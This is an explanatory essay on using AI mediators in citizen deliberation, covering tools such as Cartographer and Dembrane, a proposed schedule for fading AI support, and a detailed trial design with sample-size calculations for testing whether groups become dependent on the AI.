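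A town council could reasonably offer this kind of preparation before a meeting where it expects disagreement. To give residents more practice, it could have the chatbot ask them to write their own closing summary instead of providing one. The trial didn't test that version. It also didn't test groups in which only some members had prepared, which would probably be the case if preparation were voluntary.

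### Cartographer and the problem of framing

A similar tool is already in use in Japan. Cartographer, from the company Plural Reality, asks each person about fifteen questions by phone. It starts with simple yes-or-no questions and generates follow-ups from the answers. According to DemocracyNext, citizens' assemblies use it after members hear from an expert and before they talk in small groups. Each member first works out what they think and what they don't yet understand. The answers then appear on a screen at each table, so the conversation starts from everyone's views, not just those of the most confident speakers.

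The company's founder, Shutaro Aoyama, writing as blu3mo in *People Don’t Know What They Want*, describes a meeting of twenty residents in Ota City, a shrinking manufacturing town north of Tokyo. They discussed childcare support in the city, which already provided free school lunches. A resident who told the tool that they supported free lunches but worried about quality might be asked whether they would accept a small charge for better food. The answers showed that residents disagreed about whether quality had fallen.

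At the meeting, a parent said firmly that the lunches had got worse. The facilitator asked whether this was a fact or an impression, and after a pause she said it was an impression. The residents then began to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and they finished the session with three proposals that took account of trade-offs. Aoyama credits the preparation, but the decisive question came from an experienced human facilitator. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how well the meeting would have gone with the same facilitator and no preparation.

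An earlier version of the tool offered to draft a proposal after a short exchange. Users loved it, but Aoyama came to believe it could replace their framing of an issue with the system's. The current version can question users and test their answers, but users have to write the final position themselves. Plural Reality also designs its rules for generating questions so that outsiders can inspect them.

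Aoyama doesn't think these measures solve the problem, because the order of the questions and the wording of a summary can also shape what people think. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that a pleasant interface can lead people to mistake the system's ideas for their own. DemocracyNext adds that if a reflection tool nudges everyone towards the same few positions, its users are only complying with it.

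If a tool asks the twelve residents whether they would accept slower deliveries in return for a safer street, it frames the dispute as one between safety and deliveries. A resident who mainly cares about parking then has to go beyond the question to say so. A builder can reduce this risk by starting with an open question, such as what bothers the resident most about the street. To check whether the questions still influence people's positions, the builder could randomly assign people to different question orders and compare what they write. This test would require many more than twelve people, so it is better suited to the company that makes the tool than to a residents' group.

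### How much each question gives away

Once the discussion begins, an AI mediator can ask the group questions or give it answers. In the trials with individuals, direct answers harmed people's later performance the most. There is also some evidence in favour of questions. In *Don't just tell me, ask me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023), an experiment cited by Li and colleagues, people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI system framed its explanations as questions than when it simply stated them. But those people worked alone and had the AI's help while making their judgements. The trial by Li and colleagues compared questions with writing and with a video, so it can't show how questions compare with a chatbot that gives answers.

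An AI mediator can also do most of a group's reasoning for it by asking a question. Suppose the residents are relying on a traffic count that the council carried out during the school holidays. The mediator, having read the council's report, could intervene in several ways.

| What the AI mediator writes | What the residents still have to do |
|---|---|
| "What would you want to know before relying on this count?" | Think of the date, look it up and see why it matters |
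| "Does it matter when the council counted?" | Look up the date and see why it matters |
| "Could the school holidays have affected the count?" | Judge how much it matters |
| "The count is too low because it took place in the holidays." | Decide whether to believe it |

A mediator designed for practice would start at the top of the table and move down only if the residents got stuck. A good tutor works in a similar way, though nobody seems to have tested how this approach affects a group's later discussions. When people need a fact that none of them can find, they will learn little from another question, and they may be annoyed that the software is withholding something useful. If the residents are about to vote based on a mistaken figure, the mediator should tell them, because the decision affects neighbours who aren't in the room, and those neighbours' interests matter more than the residents'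 practice.

DemocracyNext favours tools that point out when an emerging consensus hasn't dealt with a strong objection. When a group agrees too quickly, the software could state the objection, or it could ask members who would be unhappy with the plan and why. Asking gives members practice at looking for people they have forgotten. If they can't think of anyone, the software can name a group they missed, such as delivery drivers.

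### Who should receive the prompt

An AI mediator can send a prompt to everyone, privately to one member, or to the chair. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups decided as well with private mediators as with a shared one, though participants preferred the shared one. But a public message that names a quiet member can embarrass them, as happened to one participant in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues.

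A private nudge to a quiet member avoids embarrassing them but gives the other members no practice at noticing who is silent. DemocracyNext describes software that instead privately shows the facilitator who hasn't spoken or which themes the group hasn't covered. DemocracyNext suggests using such prompts to help ordinary citizens run small groups, which would reduce the need for outside facilitators.

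If the courier goes quiet, the software detects it, but the cyclist, who is chairing, has to decide whether the courier is bored, upset or still thinking, and find a tactful way to bring him in. If the residents take turns as chair, several of them practise this. They also see a neighbour doing it, which may encourage them to do the same in other meetings.

The risk is that the chair simply reads out whatever appears on the screen. One remedy is for the software to wait three minutes after it detects that someone has gone quiet, and to prompt the chair only if nobody has invited that person to speak. The delay gives the chair a chance to notice first, and it produces a useful record of how often members managed without the prompt. It also protects people who like to listen for a long time before they speak.

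### Drafts that members have to finish

Giving a group a draft, rather than a finished summary to approve, can leave some of the work to its members. The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, shows how this can work on a larger scale. *Esch Citizens Assembly* (2026), by Anton and Thielen, whose company ran the process, documents its seven sessions between March and June 2026. The city invited 10,000 randomly selected residents to register, and 551 did. The organisers then chose a panel of about 40, meant to reflect the city's population, to advise on public spaces.

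According to DemocracyNext, members of the citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette deliberated in seven languages. The organisers first mixed languages at each table and relied on members and facilitators to interpret. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) reports that this slowed the conversation and made some people hesitant to speak. From the second session, members sat with others who shared a language, and some multilingual members moved between tables.

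A phone on each table ran Dembrane, a platform that transcribes conversations and uses AI to analyse them. Members could pause the recording to speak off the record. After each small-group discussion, members and their facilitator went through the analysis and corrected any misinterpretations. The platform translated the corrected version, and the groups used it to report to the full assembly.

Checking an analysis gives members a reason to recall what they said and argue about what they meant. But it is easier than writing the analysis, and members may miss a point that the software left out completely. The new seating let members talk more freely within each table, but they learned what other tables thought partly through software and had less practice talking across languages. The seating was probably the right choice for people who would otherwise have said nothing.

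Members did the most demanding work in the later sessions. By the fifth session, they had produced 91 "guiding ideas", such as adding more shade to public spaces. Members received these ideas already sorted into four themes, so they didn't do the sorting, which some facilitators consider the most important part of the process. But they wrote the draft recommendations in small groups, working through the problem, what the city should do, why it mattered, a possible first step and any trade-offs. The groups then reviewed one another's drafts. City officials commented on feasibility, and in the sixth session members revised the drafts again before voting.

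The facilitators also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help process documents and draft text. Anton and Thielen state that the team reviewed everything AI produced, and they treat the members' own cards, worksheets and presentations as the main source of the recommendations. The case shows that members can still write and revise their own proposals when an assembly uses AI heavily for transcription and translation. It doesn't establish whether they became better at this, because neither Anton and Thielen's report nor DemocracyNext's essay compares members' skills before and after, and both come from organisations that helped to run the assembly.

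A draft doesn't build people's skills if they accept it without reading it closely. This may have happened on Habermolt, where few users revised what their agents wrote. A designer can make it harder to accept a draft unread by leaving the contested parts blank. For the traffic scheme, the software might write, "We agree that cars go too fast. We disagree about closing the road because of ____. We could all accept ____." The residents would have to fill in the blanks before signing. Alternatively, they could write their own version first and then ask the software what they had left out, which would give them the most practice but take the longest.

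Dembrane is testing a format that shows a group's arguments as a branching network instead of a finished text. Similar arguments sit close together, unusual ones sit at the edges, and those that combine several topics sit near the center. DemocracyNext sees such pictures as material for a group to explore. A group can't adopt a diagram as its final statement, so members still have to decide what it means. But the software determines which arguments are similar, and members may not think to question that.

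### Rehearsing with simulated people

Between meetings, members can practise on simulated people, with no risk of offending anyone, and repeat a conflict as often as they like. *Rehearsal* (2023), by Shaikh and colleagues, describes a system that uses GPT-4 to simulate a conflict. It is based on a training framework called Interests, Rights, Power, which classifies what people do in a dispute. Competitive strategies include threatening someone or insisting on a fixed rule, while cooperative ones try to move the two sides towards a solution. The system plans the simulated person's next strategy and then generates a message to match, so that the role play resembles one led by an expert.

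The father could use such a system to prepare for the parking dispute. A simulated shopkeeper might threaten to complain to the council, and he could practise asking what she needs the parking spaces for instead of threatening her in return. *FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Rehearsal as showing that practice with a language model transfers to real-world outcomes, and notes that most such systems use text and simulate only one other person. Later systems cover counselling and empathy, including CoEmpaTeam (2026), which uses role play with AI characters in virtual reality.

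FaciliTrain applies the idea to facilitation. The learner listens to a conversation among three simulated people and then responds aloud as the facilitator. The system teaches five techniques: validating what someone said, inviting people to speak, offering an example, asking a follow-up question and connecting different people's points. For each technique, the learner studies a definition and examples, tries it, and gets AI feedback on which techniques the response contained. They can retry up to three times before hearing an expert's version. At the end, they facilitate a new conversation without help.

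In a pilot, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned six people to practise with the AI feedback and six to practise without it. On the final task, the two groups applied the techniques with almost the same accuracy, scoring 0.63 and 0.64 out of 1. Neither group's ratings of its own skill rose significantly. The feedback group became less comfortable with facilitating and the other group became more comfortable, but the feedback group had started out much more comfortable, so it had more room to decline.

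With only six people in each group, the pilot could not rule out a useful benefit. Everyone practised on the simulated conversations, so the pilot tested the feedback but not whether the simulation itself taught people anything. The final task also used simulated people, so testing whether the skills carried over would require a meeting of real residents.

Participants' comments are more helpful to a designer than their scores. All twelve found connecting different people's points the hardest technique, because they had to remember what several speakers had said. Jiang and colleagues suggest having learners recall the earlier points first. Eight of the twelve thought the simulated people sounded too much alike. The simulated speakers also never talked over each other, and there was little conflict. Practice like this could give the father false confidence about a real meeting, where the shopkeeper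 might interrupt him and bring up something he said last year.

Almost everyone preferred practising with AI feedback to practising without it, even though the scores were equal. That preference matters because people are more likely to keep practising if they find it worthwhile. Still, a council with a limited budget should probably treat simulated practice as a warm-up and spend more on giving residents turns at chairing real meetings.

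### A six-session fading schedule

The schedule below is an untested proposal. It assumes that the twelve residents meet monthly to discuss a different local issue each time and want to run their own meetings by the end. The schedule removes the AI mediator's tasks one at a time. Fading seems to work better when a fellow learner checks on people, so a named resident watches each task after the software stops doing it. An observer, such as a volunteer from another street, does the counting.

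| Session | What the AI does | Which member takes over | Result that permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions each resident beforehand. Privately tells the chair who has gone quiet and which claims lack a reason. Drafts a summary with the disagreements left blank. | The courier chairs and keeps the speaking list. | The chair acts on at least two-thirds of the prompts, and the residents fill in the blanks themselves. |
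| 2 | Does the same, but waits three minutes before each prompt. | The cyclist chairs, and the courier watches for quiet members. | Residents bring in a quiet member before the prompt at least four times out of six. |
| 3 | Stops tracking who has spoken. Still prompts the chair about claims without reasons, after three minutes. | The father chairs, and the engineer asks whether doubtful claims are facts or impressions. | Residents question an unsupported claim before the prompt at least four times out of six. |
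| 4 | Questions residents beforehand but sends nothing during the meeting. Afterwards, lists anything missing from their summary. | The engineer chairs, and the shopkeeper writes the summary. | The list contains nothing that any resident considers important. |
| 5 | Only checks the summary. | The shopkeeper chairs. The cyclist pairs up residents beforehand, and they question each other from a printed card. | At least ten of the twelve can state an opponent's main reason to that person's satisfaction. |
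| 6 | Nothing. | A resident chosen by lot chairs and assigns the other jobs. | The residents share out turns, test doubtful claims and write a summary that everyone accepts as accurate. The AI then stays off. |

In the fifth session, residents question each other in pairs instead of writing their answers alone. In the trial by Li and colleagues, writing did not improve the discussion, but a conversation with a chatbot did. If the benefit came from having someone ask the questions, a neighbour with a printed card might provide some of it. The residents would also practise listening, which they don't do when a chatbot questions them. A neighbour may be less neutral than a chatbot, though, so the card should include an instruction to ask questions and not to argue.

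If the residents miss a target, they repeat the session. If they fail at only one task in the sixth session, the software resumes only that task. For example, if they struggle to write summaries, they still manage their own speaking turns. The residents should know before each meeting which tasks the software no longer does, because people may wait for a prompt if they expect one.

The numerical targets are judgement calls, and a group can pass them by luck. If the residents notice a quiet member only half the time, they still have a 34% chance of doing so at least four times out of six (22 of the 64 equally likely outcomes). A group that notices 80% of the time has a 90% chance of passing. Requiring a pass at two meetings in a row would cut the weaker group's chance to about 12% and the stronger group's to about 81%. Six sessions is therefore the shortest version of the schedule, and a group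 that has time should take longer.

Some kinds of support don't need to fade. In a group like the Esch assembly, removing translation would exclude people without teaching them anything useful for the meeting, and a member who is hard of hearing shouldn't have to give up live captions. The fading schedule also suits only groups that will keep meeting.

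## How to test whether a group has become dependent

A group that completes the fading schedule knows that it can run a meeting without the AI mediator, but not whether it would deliberate better if it had never used one. To find out, an evaluator has to compare it with groups that practised in other ways. The protocol proposed below combines parts of existing experiments, but nobody has run it as a whole.

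The evaluator randomly assigns groups of five people to four arms. Every group discusses the same topics for the same length of time, but the support differs by arm.

| Arm | Support during practice |
|---|---|
| AI synthesis | An AI mediator summarises the discussion, weighs the arguments and drafts the group statement |
| AI prompts | An AI mediator asks questions and privately tells the chair who has gone quiet, but never summarises or drafts |
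| Trained facilitator | A person guides the discussion and teaches members to do the same |
| No facilitator | None |

The same language model should run both AI arms, so that they differ only in how much of the work they leave to members. The arm with a trained facilitator is expensive. Parisi and colleagues left it out because few people would hire a professional for a five-minute meeting, and because differences between facilitators make the comparison less clear. But a town council choosing between software and a trained facilitator needs to know how the two compare, which Córdova and colleagues list as an open question.

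A group has become dependent if it does worse than groups that had no practice at all. All four arms meet regularly, so comparing them can reveal forgone learning but not dependence. A fifth set of groups therefore takes the tests without meeting in between.

| Week | Activity | Support | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline test | None | Everyone |
| 2 to 5 | Four practice discussions, each on a different topic | According to arm | The four arms |
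| 6 | First test, on a new topic | None | Everyone |
| 12 | Final test, on another new topic, then a second discussion in which half the groups have swapped members | None | Everyone |

In each test, a group runs its own half-hour discussion of a local dispute, and the evaluator takes the measures already described. The evaluator should choose one of these in advance as the main score, perhaps the DQI, coded by people who don't know which arm a group was in.

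Topics differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should rotate them. If a third of the groups in each arm discuss parking in week 1, a third in week 6 and a third in week 12, an easy topic can't be mistaken for progress. The topics also have to divide the members. Li and colleagues tried to put supporters and opponents of a policy in every group but found too few people on one side, so 53% of their groups on public broadcasting had no opposing views. Like-minded groups had poorer discussions overall. A short poll before the trial would show which topics split people more evenly.

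### Why every arm takes the same test

A fair test of dependence compares the unaided scores of groups that practised with an AI mediator and groups that practised without one. Comparing a group's own scores with and without its mediator makes every useful tool look harmful, because scores fall when a useful tool is removed. Suppose a group scores 80 with the mediator and 75 without it, while groups that practised alone score 70. The drop from 80 to 75 looks like dependence, but the group still deliberates better unaided than the groups that practised alone.

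The tests need new topics because people may do well on an old one by remembering what the AI told them, as may have happened in the trial by Cruces and colleagues. The delay matters because Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after they lost access to their chatbot, and say they don't know whether the harm lasts for hours or days. A group that does badly in week 6 but recovers by week 12 was probably just unused to working without the AI, rather than dependent on it.

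The baseline test shows whether the arms started out equal. It is also the only safe basis for excluding anyone, because practice can change how people behave afterwards. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups under rules set in advance: 42 because someone didn't cast a final vote, four because a member sent no messages, and two because the group sent fewer than ten messages in total. Those rules were reasonable for a single session, but in a test of dependence, a group with a silent member may have forgotten how to include people, and excluding it would hide that harm.

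If the evaluator pays bonuses for good work in the tests, they can rank people only against others in the same arm with similar education, as Cruces and colleagues did. That way, nobody has a lower chance of a bonus because of their arm.

### Taking the support away fairly

When researchers switch off an AI mediator, a panel disappears from the screen and the group may feel that it has lost something, while groups that never had a mediator notice no change. If the groups that had one then do worse, the cause could be a loss of skill or just the disruption.

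In the reading trial, Liu and colleagues dealt with this by also giving the people who worked alone a sidebar, which showed general test-taking tips and was later removed. A group trial can do the same by giving every arm a panel beside the chat during practice. The panel shows the mediator's messages in the two AI arms, a human facilitator's messages in the third arm, and a few general tips on discussion in the fourth. It then disappears for everyone, and the evaluator tells all the groups in the same words that they will run the meeting themselves. The groups that only take the tests should see the tips at baseline, so that they lose a panel too.

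This works only if everyone types. A facilitator's departure is hard to imitate in a school hall, so anyone running an in-person trial would have to accept some disruption and rely more on the final test.

### Why some groups swap members

A group may do badly because its members reason less well, or because they have never worked out who does what. Researchers use the term "transactive memory system" for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which groups assembled electronics. Groups that had trained together remembered more, coordinated better and performed better than groups whose members had trained separately.

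This knowledge doesn't transfer well from one group to another. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, give the example of a market researcher who writes good survey questions and joins a new team, where her colleagues expect her to handle the sampling as well. She is less effective there even though her skill hasn't changed. They also cite a study of surgeons whose results for the same operation differed dramatically between hospitals.

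Swapping members separates these two kinds of ability, because people who move to a new group keep their own skills but lose the old group's arrangements. A psychology dissertation, *The Effects of Manipulating Salience of Expertise and Membership Change*, used this method with a memory task. Some groups stayed together for seven trials, while others broke up after the fourth and formed entirely new groups.

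In the proposed trial, half the groups in each arm swap members with other groups from the same arm before the last discussion. Suppose that among groups that stay together, those that practised unaided score 70 and those that had AI synthesis score 62. If the swapped groups score 63 and 62, the unaided groups' advantage came mostly from what they had built together, and the mediator had kept the other groups from building it. If the swapped groups also score 70 and 62, the advantage came from members' individual abilities.

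The separation isn't perfect. Argote and Ren point out that routines, meaning fixed ways of doing a task, depend less on particular people. If every group in an arm learned to go round the table before deciding, that habit would survive the swap and look like individual skill. Testing whether swapping hurts one arm more than another also takes about four times as many groups as comparing two arms, so an affordable trial would detect only a large difference.

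### Checking for secret AI use

The tests don't work if members secretly ask a chatbot what to say. People who have just spent a month with an AI mediator may be the most likely to do this, which would hide the dependence the trial is meant to detect.

The best evidence on how often this happens is fairly reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and took part in studies through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The researchers compared people's ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions and found AI help in 1% of them. Five percent of the people accounted for 64% of those cases. The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have.

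Rates of AI use among study participants vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports surveys of 250 people suggesting that under 10% of participants used AI on Prolific, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A group is also more likely than a single participant to include an AI user. If each person has a 1% chance of using AI, about 5% of groups of five will contain at least one user, and this rises to 41% if each person has a 10% chance.

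An evaluator can take three precautions with online groups:

- Ask people not to use AI, and explain why. Prolific cites research in which this reduced use from 10.9% to 7.1%, and recommends repeating the request before important questions.
- Record typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, with participants' consent. Xu and Malkin found pasting to be a relatively reliable sign of AI use.
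- Pay someone to read the flagged transcripts. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions where people had used AI despite clear instructions not to, and the researchers running those studies had approved and paid for all 60.

Ordinary attention checks don't help detect chatbot use, because a chatbot can pass them. Blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers in Xu and Malkin's survey on Mechanical Turk, and it also removes the clearest evidence that a participant used a chatbot.

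The evaluator should keep groups with suspected AI use in the main analysis, run a second analysis without them, and report how many there were in each arm. If members of the AI arms open a chatbot against instructions more often than members of the other arms, that is itself a sign of dependence.

### How many groups the trial needs

People in a discussion influence one another, so five members produce one group score, not five independent ones. Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people, but for statistical purposes they had 46 groups in each condition. The number of groups needed in each arm is:

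n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations of group scores. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the evaluator will tolerate, and is 1.960 for the usual two-sided 5% test. The value of z₂ depends on how often the trial should detect a real difference (its power), and is 0.842 for 80% power. Li and colleagues found a benefit of about 0.3 from their chatbot. Detecting a difference of 0.3 takes 2 × 2.802² / 0.09 = 174.5, or 175 groups per arm.

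By the same formula, an earlier trial with 46 groups per condition could reliably detect only differences of about 0.58 or more. Li and colleagues had around 130 per condition and report over 80% power for a difference of about 0.3, but the formula gives 68%. Their figure is right only if adjusting for people's opinions and backgrounds removed about a quarter of the variation in scores. Adjusting for baseline scores could have a similar effect here. If baseline and final scores correlate at 0.5, the number of groups needed per condition falls from 175 to 131, but it would be unwise to count on this without a pilot.

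Showing that a tool does no harm takes more groups, because a trial can easily miss a real difference. The evaluator has to decide how much harm is tolerable (the margin) and then rule out anything worse. With a margin of 0.2 and a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645 and the formula gives 2 × 2.487² / 0.04, or about 310 groups per arm. This assumes that the tool is harmless. If it does harm of 0.05, the number rises to about 550.

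A study also needs more groups than the formula gives, because people drop out. Parisi and colleagues used a version of the formula without the 2, because each of their groups tried every condition and served as its own comparison. A test of dependence can't compare a group with itself in this way, since a group can't unlearn what it has practised. Their version gives 264 groups, or 792 people, for their larger experiment. They recruited 796, which left almost no allowance for dropout. Because they discarded any group that lost a member, they ended with 225 groups, even though the experiment was a single session of less than an hour.

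A twelve-week trial will lose more participants. If each member has an 85% chance of staying to the end, only 61% of three-person groups (0.85³) will still have all their members. Groups of five can lose two members and still hold a discussion, and 97% of them would have at least three people left.

| Aim | Groups per arm at the end | Trios to recruit | Groups of five to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
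| Detect a difference of 0.3 | 175 | 285 | 180 |
| Rule out harm greater than 0.2 | 310 | 505 | 319 |

For the first aim, this means 855 people per arm in groups of three or 900 in groups of five. Groups of five require slightly more people, but far fewer groups are lost, which limits the bias if one arm makes people more likely to drop out. The 85% retention rate has to apply to the whole trial. If it applied to each of the six return visits, only 5% of the groups of three would finish with all their members.

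These numbers are enough for one main comparison, which should probably be AI synthesis against no facilitator in the final test. If the evaluator wants to give equal weight to comparing each kind of support with no facilitator, a stricter test raises the requirement from 175 to 233 groups. Secret AI use could also raise the requirement. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI use in 10% of responses shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36. A similar loss here would shrink the effect from 0.30 to 0.27, which would take 216 groups to detect.

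The trial also needs many facilitators. Groups that share a facilitator tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent groups. Suppose 5% of the variation in scores comes from differences between facilitators. If 35 facilitators each take five groups, the 175 groups provide about as much information as 146 independent groups. If five facilitators each take 35 groups, the 175 groups provide only about as much as 65.

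At the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, seven one-hour visits for four arms of 900 people each would cost $504,000. The groups that only take the tests would add $54,000, and the facilitators' pay would be extra. A funder who can't afford this should run fewer arms, because a trial with enough groups to compare AI synthesis with no facilitator is more useful than one that includes every arm but has too few groups in each.

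### How to read the results

The scores in this table are invented. Every arm starts at 60 out of 100, and the standard deviation of group scores is 20, so a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is 6 points and the margin of 0.2 is 4 points. The last three columns of scores come from the final test.

| AI groups, first test | AI groups | Practised unaided | Tests only | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
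| 76 | 75 | 70 | 60 | Skill built: the AI groups learned more than they would have by practising alone |
| 63 | 62 | 70 | 60 | Forgone learning: they lost nothing, but missed most of the benefit of practice |
| 51 | 50 | 70 | 60 | Dependence: they would have done better not to meet at all |
| 52 | 69 | 70 | 60 | A temporary slump: they needed time to get used to working alone |
| 61 | 61 | 62 | 60 | No detectable change: neither the AI nor unaided practice made much difference |

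The last row is the easiest to misread as showing no harm, because the AI groups are only one point behind those that practised unaided. With 175 groups per arm, the true shortfall could plausibly be as large as 4.5 points, which is beyond the margin. With 310 groups per arm, the limit is 3.6 points, which is within the margin, and the evaluator could reasonably say that the tool did no serious harm. Even then, the result would apply only to four weeks of practice. If unaided practice taught people almost nothing in that time, the AI groups had little learning to miss out on.

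The other two arms help to explain the result. If the AI groups that only received prompts score 70 and those with AI synthesis score 62, the problem is that the software did the synthesis for the group, and a redesign could fix it. If both score 62 and the groups with a trained facilitator score 75, the facilitator did something that neither version of the software did. If the facilitated groups also score 62, the problem isn't specific to AI, because any outside help seems to get in the way of learning.

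### A cheap check for one organisation

The twelve residents can run a rough test on themselves without recruiting hundreds of groups. Before they start using an AI mediator, they record three ordinary meetings. Once they start, they hold every fourth meeting without it. Someone from outside the group scores the transcripts of all the unaided meetings against a short checklist, which includes whether members shared out turns, answered objections and tested doubtful claims. To keep the scoring blind, another person first removes the dates and any mention of the AI mediator, and shuffles the old transcripts in with the new ones.

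The residents should set the agenda four meetings ahead so that they aren't tempted to save the easy items for the meeting without the mediator. They also need a rule for when to act, such as taking a task back from the software if two unaided meetings in a row score lower than all three of the original meetings.

This rule is crude. Even if the group's ability hasn't changed, any two unaided meetings have a 10% chance of triggering a warning, because five meetings contain ten possible pairs, each equally likely to rank lowest. If the group's ability falls by as much as its scores normally vary from one meeting to the next, the rule has only about a 36% chance of catching the fall in a given pair. A group that meets monthly will have just three unaided meetings a year, so it can't get a warning until the eighth month.

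Without a comparison group, the check can't show whether residents would have learned more without the mediator. Scores could also fall for other reasons, such as a nastier dispute or the departure of the resident who used to keep the speaking list. The unaided meetings are themselves practice, which may help the residents by preventing some of the loss the check is meant to detect. But this also makes a good result weak evidence about groups that leave the mediator on all the time.

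An organisation that runs several groups can run a better test with little extra work. A council with ten residents' groups could draw lots so that five start using the mediator now and five start six months later. During those six months, it can compare the two sets in meetings held without the mediator, with local news and time of year the same for both. Ten groups are far too few to detect anything but a very large difference, but several councils could pool their results if they used the same checklist.

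## When to let AI do part of the group's work

Most people deciding whether to use an AI mediator don't have time for a twelve-week trial. A commissioner, who orders and pays for a discussion, has to judge in advance how much practice people would lose and whether they would get enough in return.

### The case for using AI

Most discussions have no facilitator, so using software often doesn't replace a person. Even DemocracyNext, which is wary of automation, accepts that there are too few skilled facilitators to meet demand. Deliberative polls need careful sampling, a venue and payments to participants. Enríquez and colleagues note that even well-funded polls reach only a few hundred people. They also report that the price of AI output of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold each year, and with software the only added cost per participant is computing.

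Ordinary public meetings also favour people with time, confidence and a talent for speaking, and they tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and people who aren't fluent in the language. A nurse who types her answer after a night shift, or a tenant who follows the discussion through live translation, gets some practice at deliberating that she would otherwise have missed.

The interests of people outside the discussion also matter. If software finds a flaw in a fire-safety plan, the tenants who stayed at home are safer regardless of who found it. But this argument only supports tools that improve decisions, and AI mediators clearly improved decisions in the hiring experiment but not in the city experiment.

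### The case against

If one purpose of self-government is to educate citizens, as Mill thought, then a tool that does their work for them defeats that purpose. Sætra adds in Communications of the ACM that people tend to see AI-written statements as neutral, and may therefore examine them less critically. Criticising the draft is one of the few tasks the Habermas Machine leaves to group members, so they could lose that practice too.

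People may also feel that the result isn't theirs. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that goals written by a language model scored higher than people's own on a standard checklist for well-formed goals, but people felt less ownership of them. Those who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to have acted on their goals two weeks later. Ownership may not have caused the action, since caring about a goal could lead to both, and the study looked at individuals' goals rather than a group's. Still, ownership could matter when a group relies on its members to carry out what they agreed, as when residents who signed the statement also have to paint the crossing.

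Earlier research reviewed in *Vibe Interventions* (2026) found that people feel more ownership of AI-generated text when they have more influence over it, but that personalising the text is not enough by itself. An AI-written group statement that fits everyone's views may therefore feel less like the group's own than a clumsier one that members have argued over. However, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments usually felt that they had influenced the outcome.

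There might also be fewer human facilitators. People learn to facilitate by running small, simple meetings, which are the easiest for software to take over. If that happens, fewer people will be ready for difficult meetings, such as one where someone bursts into tears. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening. DemocracyNext also worries about relying on a few large AI companies, because groups that no longer know how to manage without the tool could lose it after a price rise or a political dispute.

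Much of the case against letting AI do part of a group's work depends on how often its members deliberate. If software sorts the answers, someone who takes part in one consultation in ten years loses little practice, but someone who meets the same neighbours every month could lose a lot. Whoever commissions a discussion can therefore start by asking whether participants would otherwise have done the task themselves, and whether they will need to do it again.

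### Three classes of automation

DemocracyNext sorts automation by what it costs participants in practice. The labels in this table paraphrase its descriptions.

| Class | Examples | What participants lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly free | Transcription, translation, captions, scheduling | Almost nothing |
| Costly but sometimes worth it | A first-draft summary, or a shortened list of questions for experts | Some practice, in return for speed or reach |
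| Self-defeating | Making sense of the discussion, facilitating it, or meeting the other people | The activity that makes it deliberation |

The extreme case is a simulated public, in which software models people from data and generates their answers to questions. This might predict public opinion quickly and cheaply, but citizens don't listen to each other or learn anything in the process.

Transcription is a good task to give to AI. The member who used to take the minutes loses some practice at careful listening, but can now join in the discussion. The main risk is inaccuracy, for example if the software garbles what people with strong accents say, so members should be able to correct the record.

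It is harder to decide whether AI should write the first draft of a summary, because the harm depends on what members do with the draft. Members who argue over what it left out are still doing much of the work, but if they approve six drafts in a row without changing a word, the software is in practice writing their conclusions.

Letting AI write a citizens' assembly's conclusions defeats part of the assembly's purpose, which is for people to practise reaching a judgement together. This doesn't seem to be a problem for every group. Ten strangers who meet once to advise a hospital on its signs need to make a decision but have little reason to improve as a team. If software gives them a better answer that they understand and have criticised, patients gain more than the group loses.

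DemocracyNext raises an objection to its own scheme, which is that handing over to AI the work of making sense of a discussion might free people for something more valuable, as calculators freed them for harder mathematics. That could happen, but only if there is harder work to move on to and people then do it. Transcription meets these conditions when it lets a facilitator watch people's faces instead of writing. A summary meets them if the group spends the time saved on a difficult trade-off, but not if the meeting just ends early. An AI-written conclusion leaves the group nothing harder to do, because reaching a shared judgement is the hardest part of deliberation.

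### Whether people would take part

These benefits are no use if AI discourages people from taking part. In February 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch ran a survey experiment, having published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* reports the results for 1,850 adults who reflected the German population in age, gender, region and education.

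Each person read descriptions of six of the survey's twelve discussion tasks, three done by AI and three by humans. For each task, they rated their interest in taking part and the quality of discussion they expected.

| Share of ratings above the midpoint | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Willingness fell more among people who saw AI as risky, and less among those who saw benefits in it or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference. Respondents rated AI about the same as humans for checking facts, but were especially hesitant about letting it process information and arguments, which is what public bodies mostly use it for.

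Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the experiment is good evidence that mentioning AI makes an invitation less attractive. It can't show how many people would stay away, because respondents gave up no time and never tried the tools. Income, education and having young children hardly affected their answers, although time and money often matter when people have to attend. The survey also compared AI with a human facilitator, when the real alternative may be no facilitator or no discussion.

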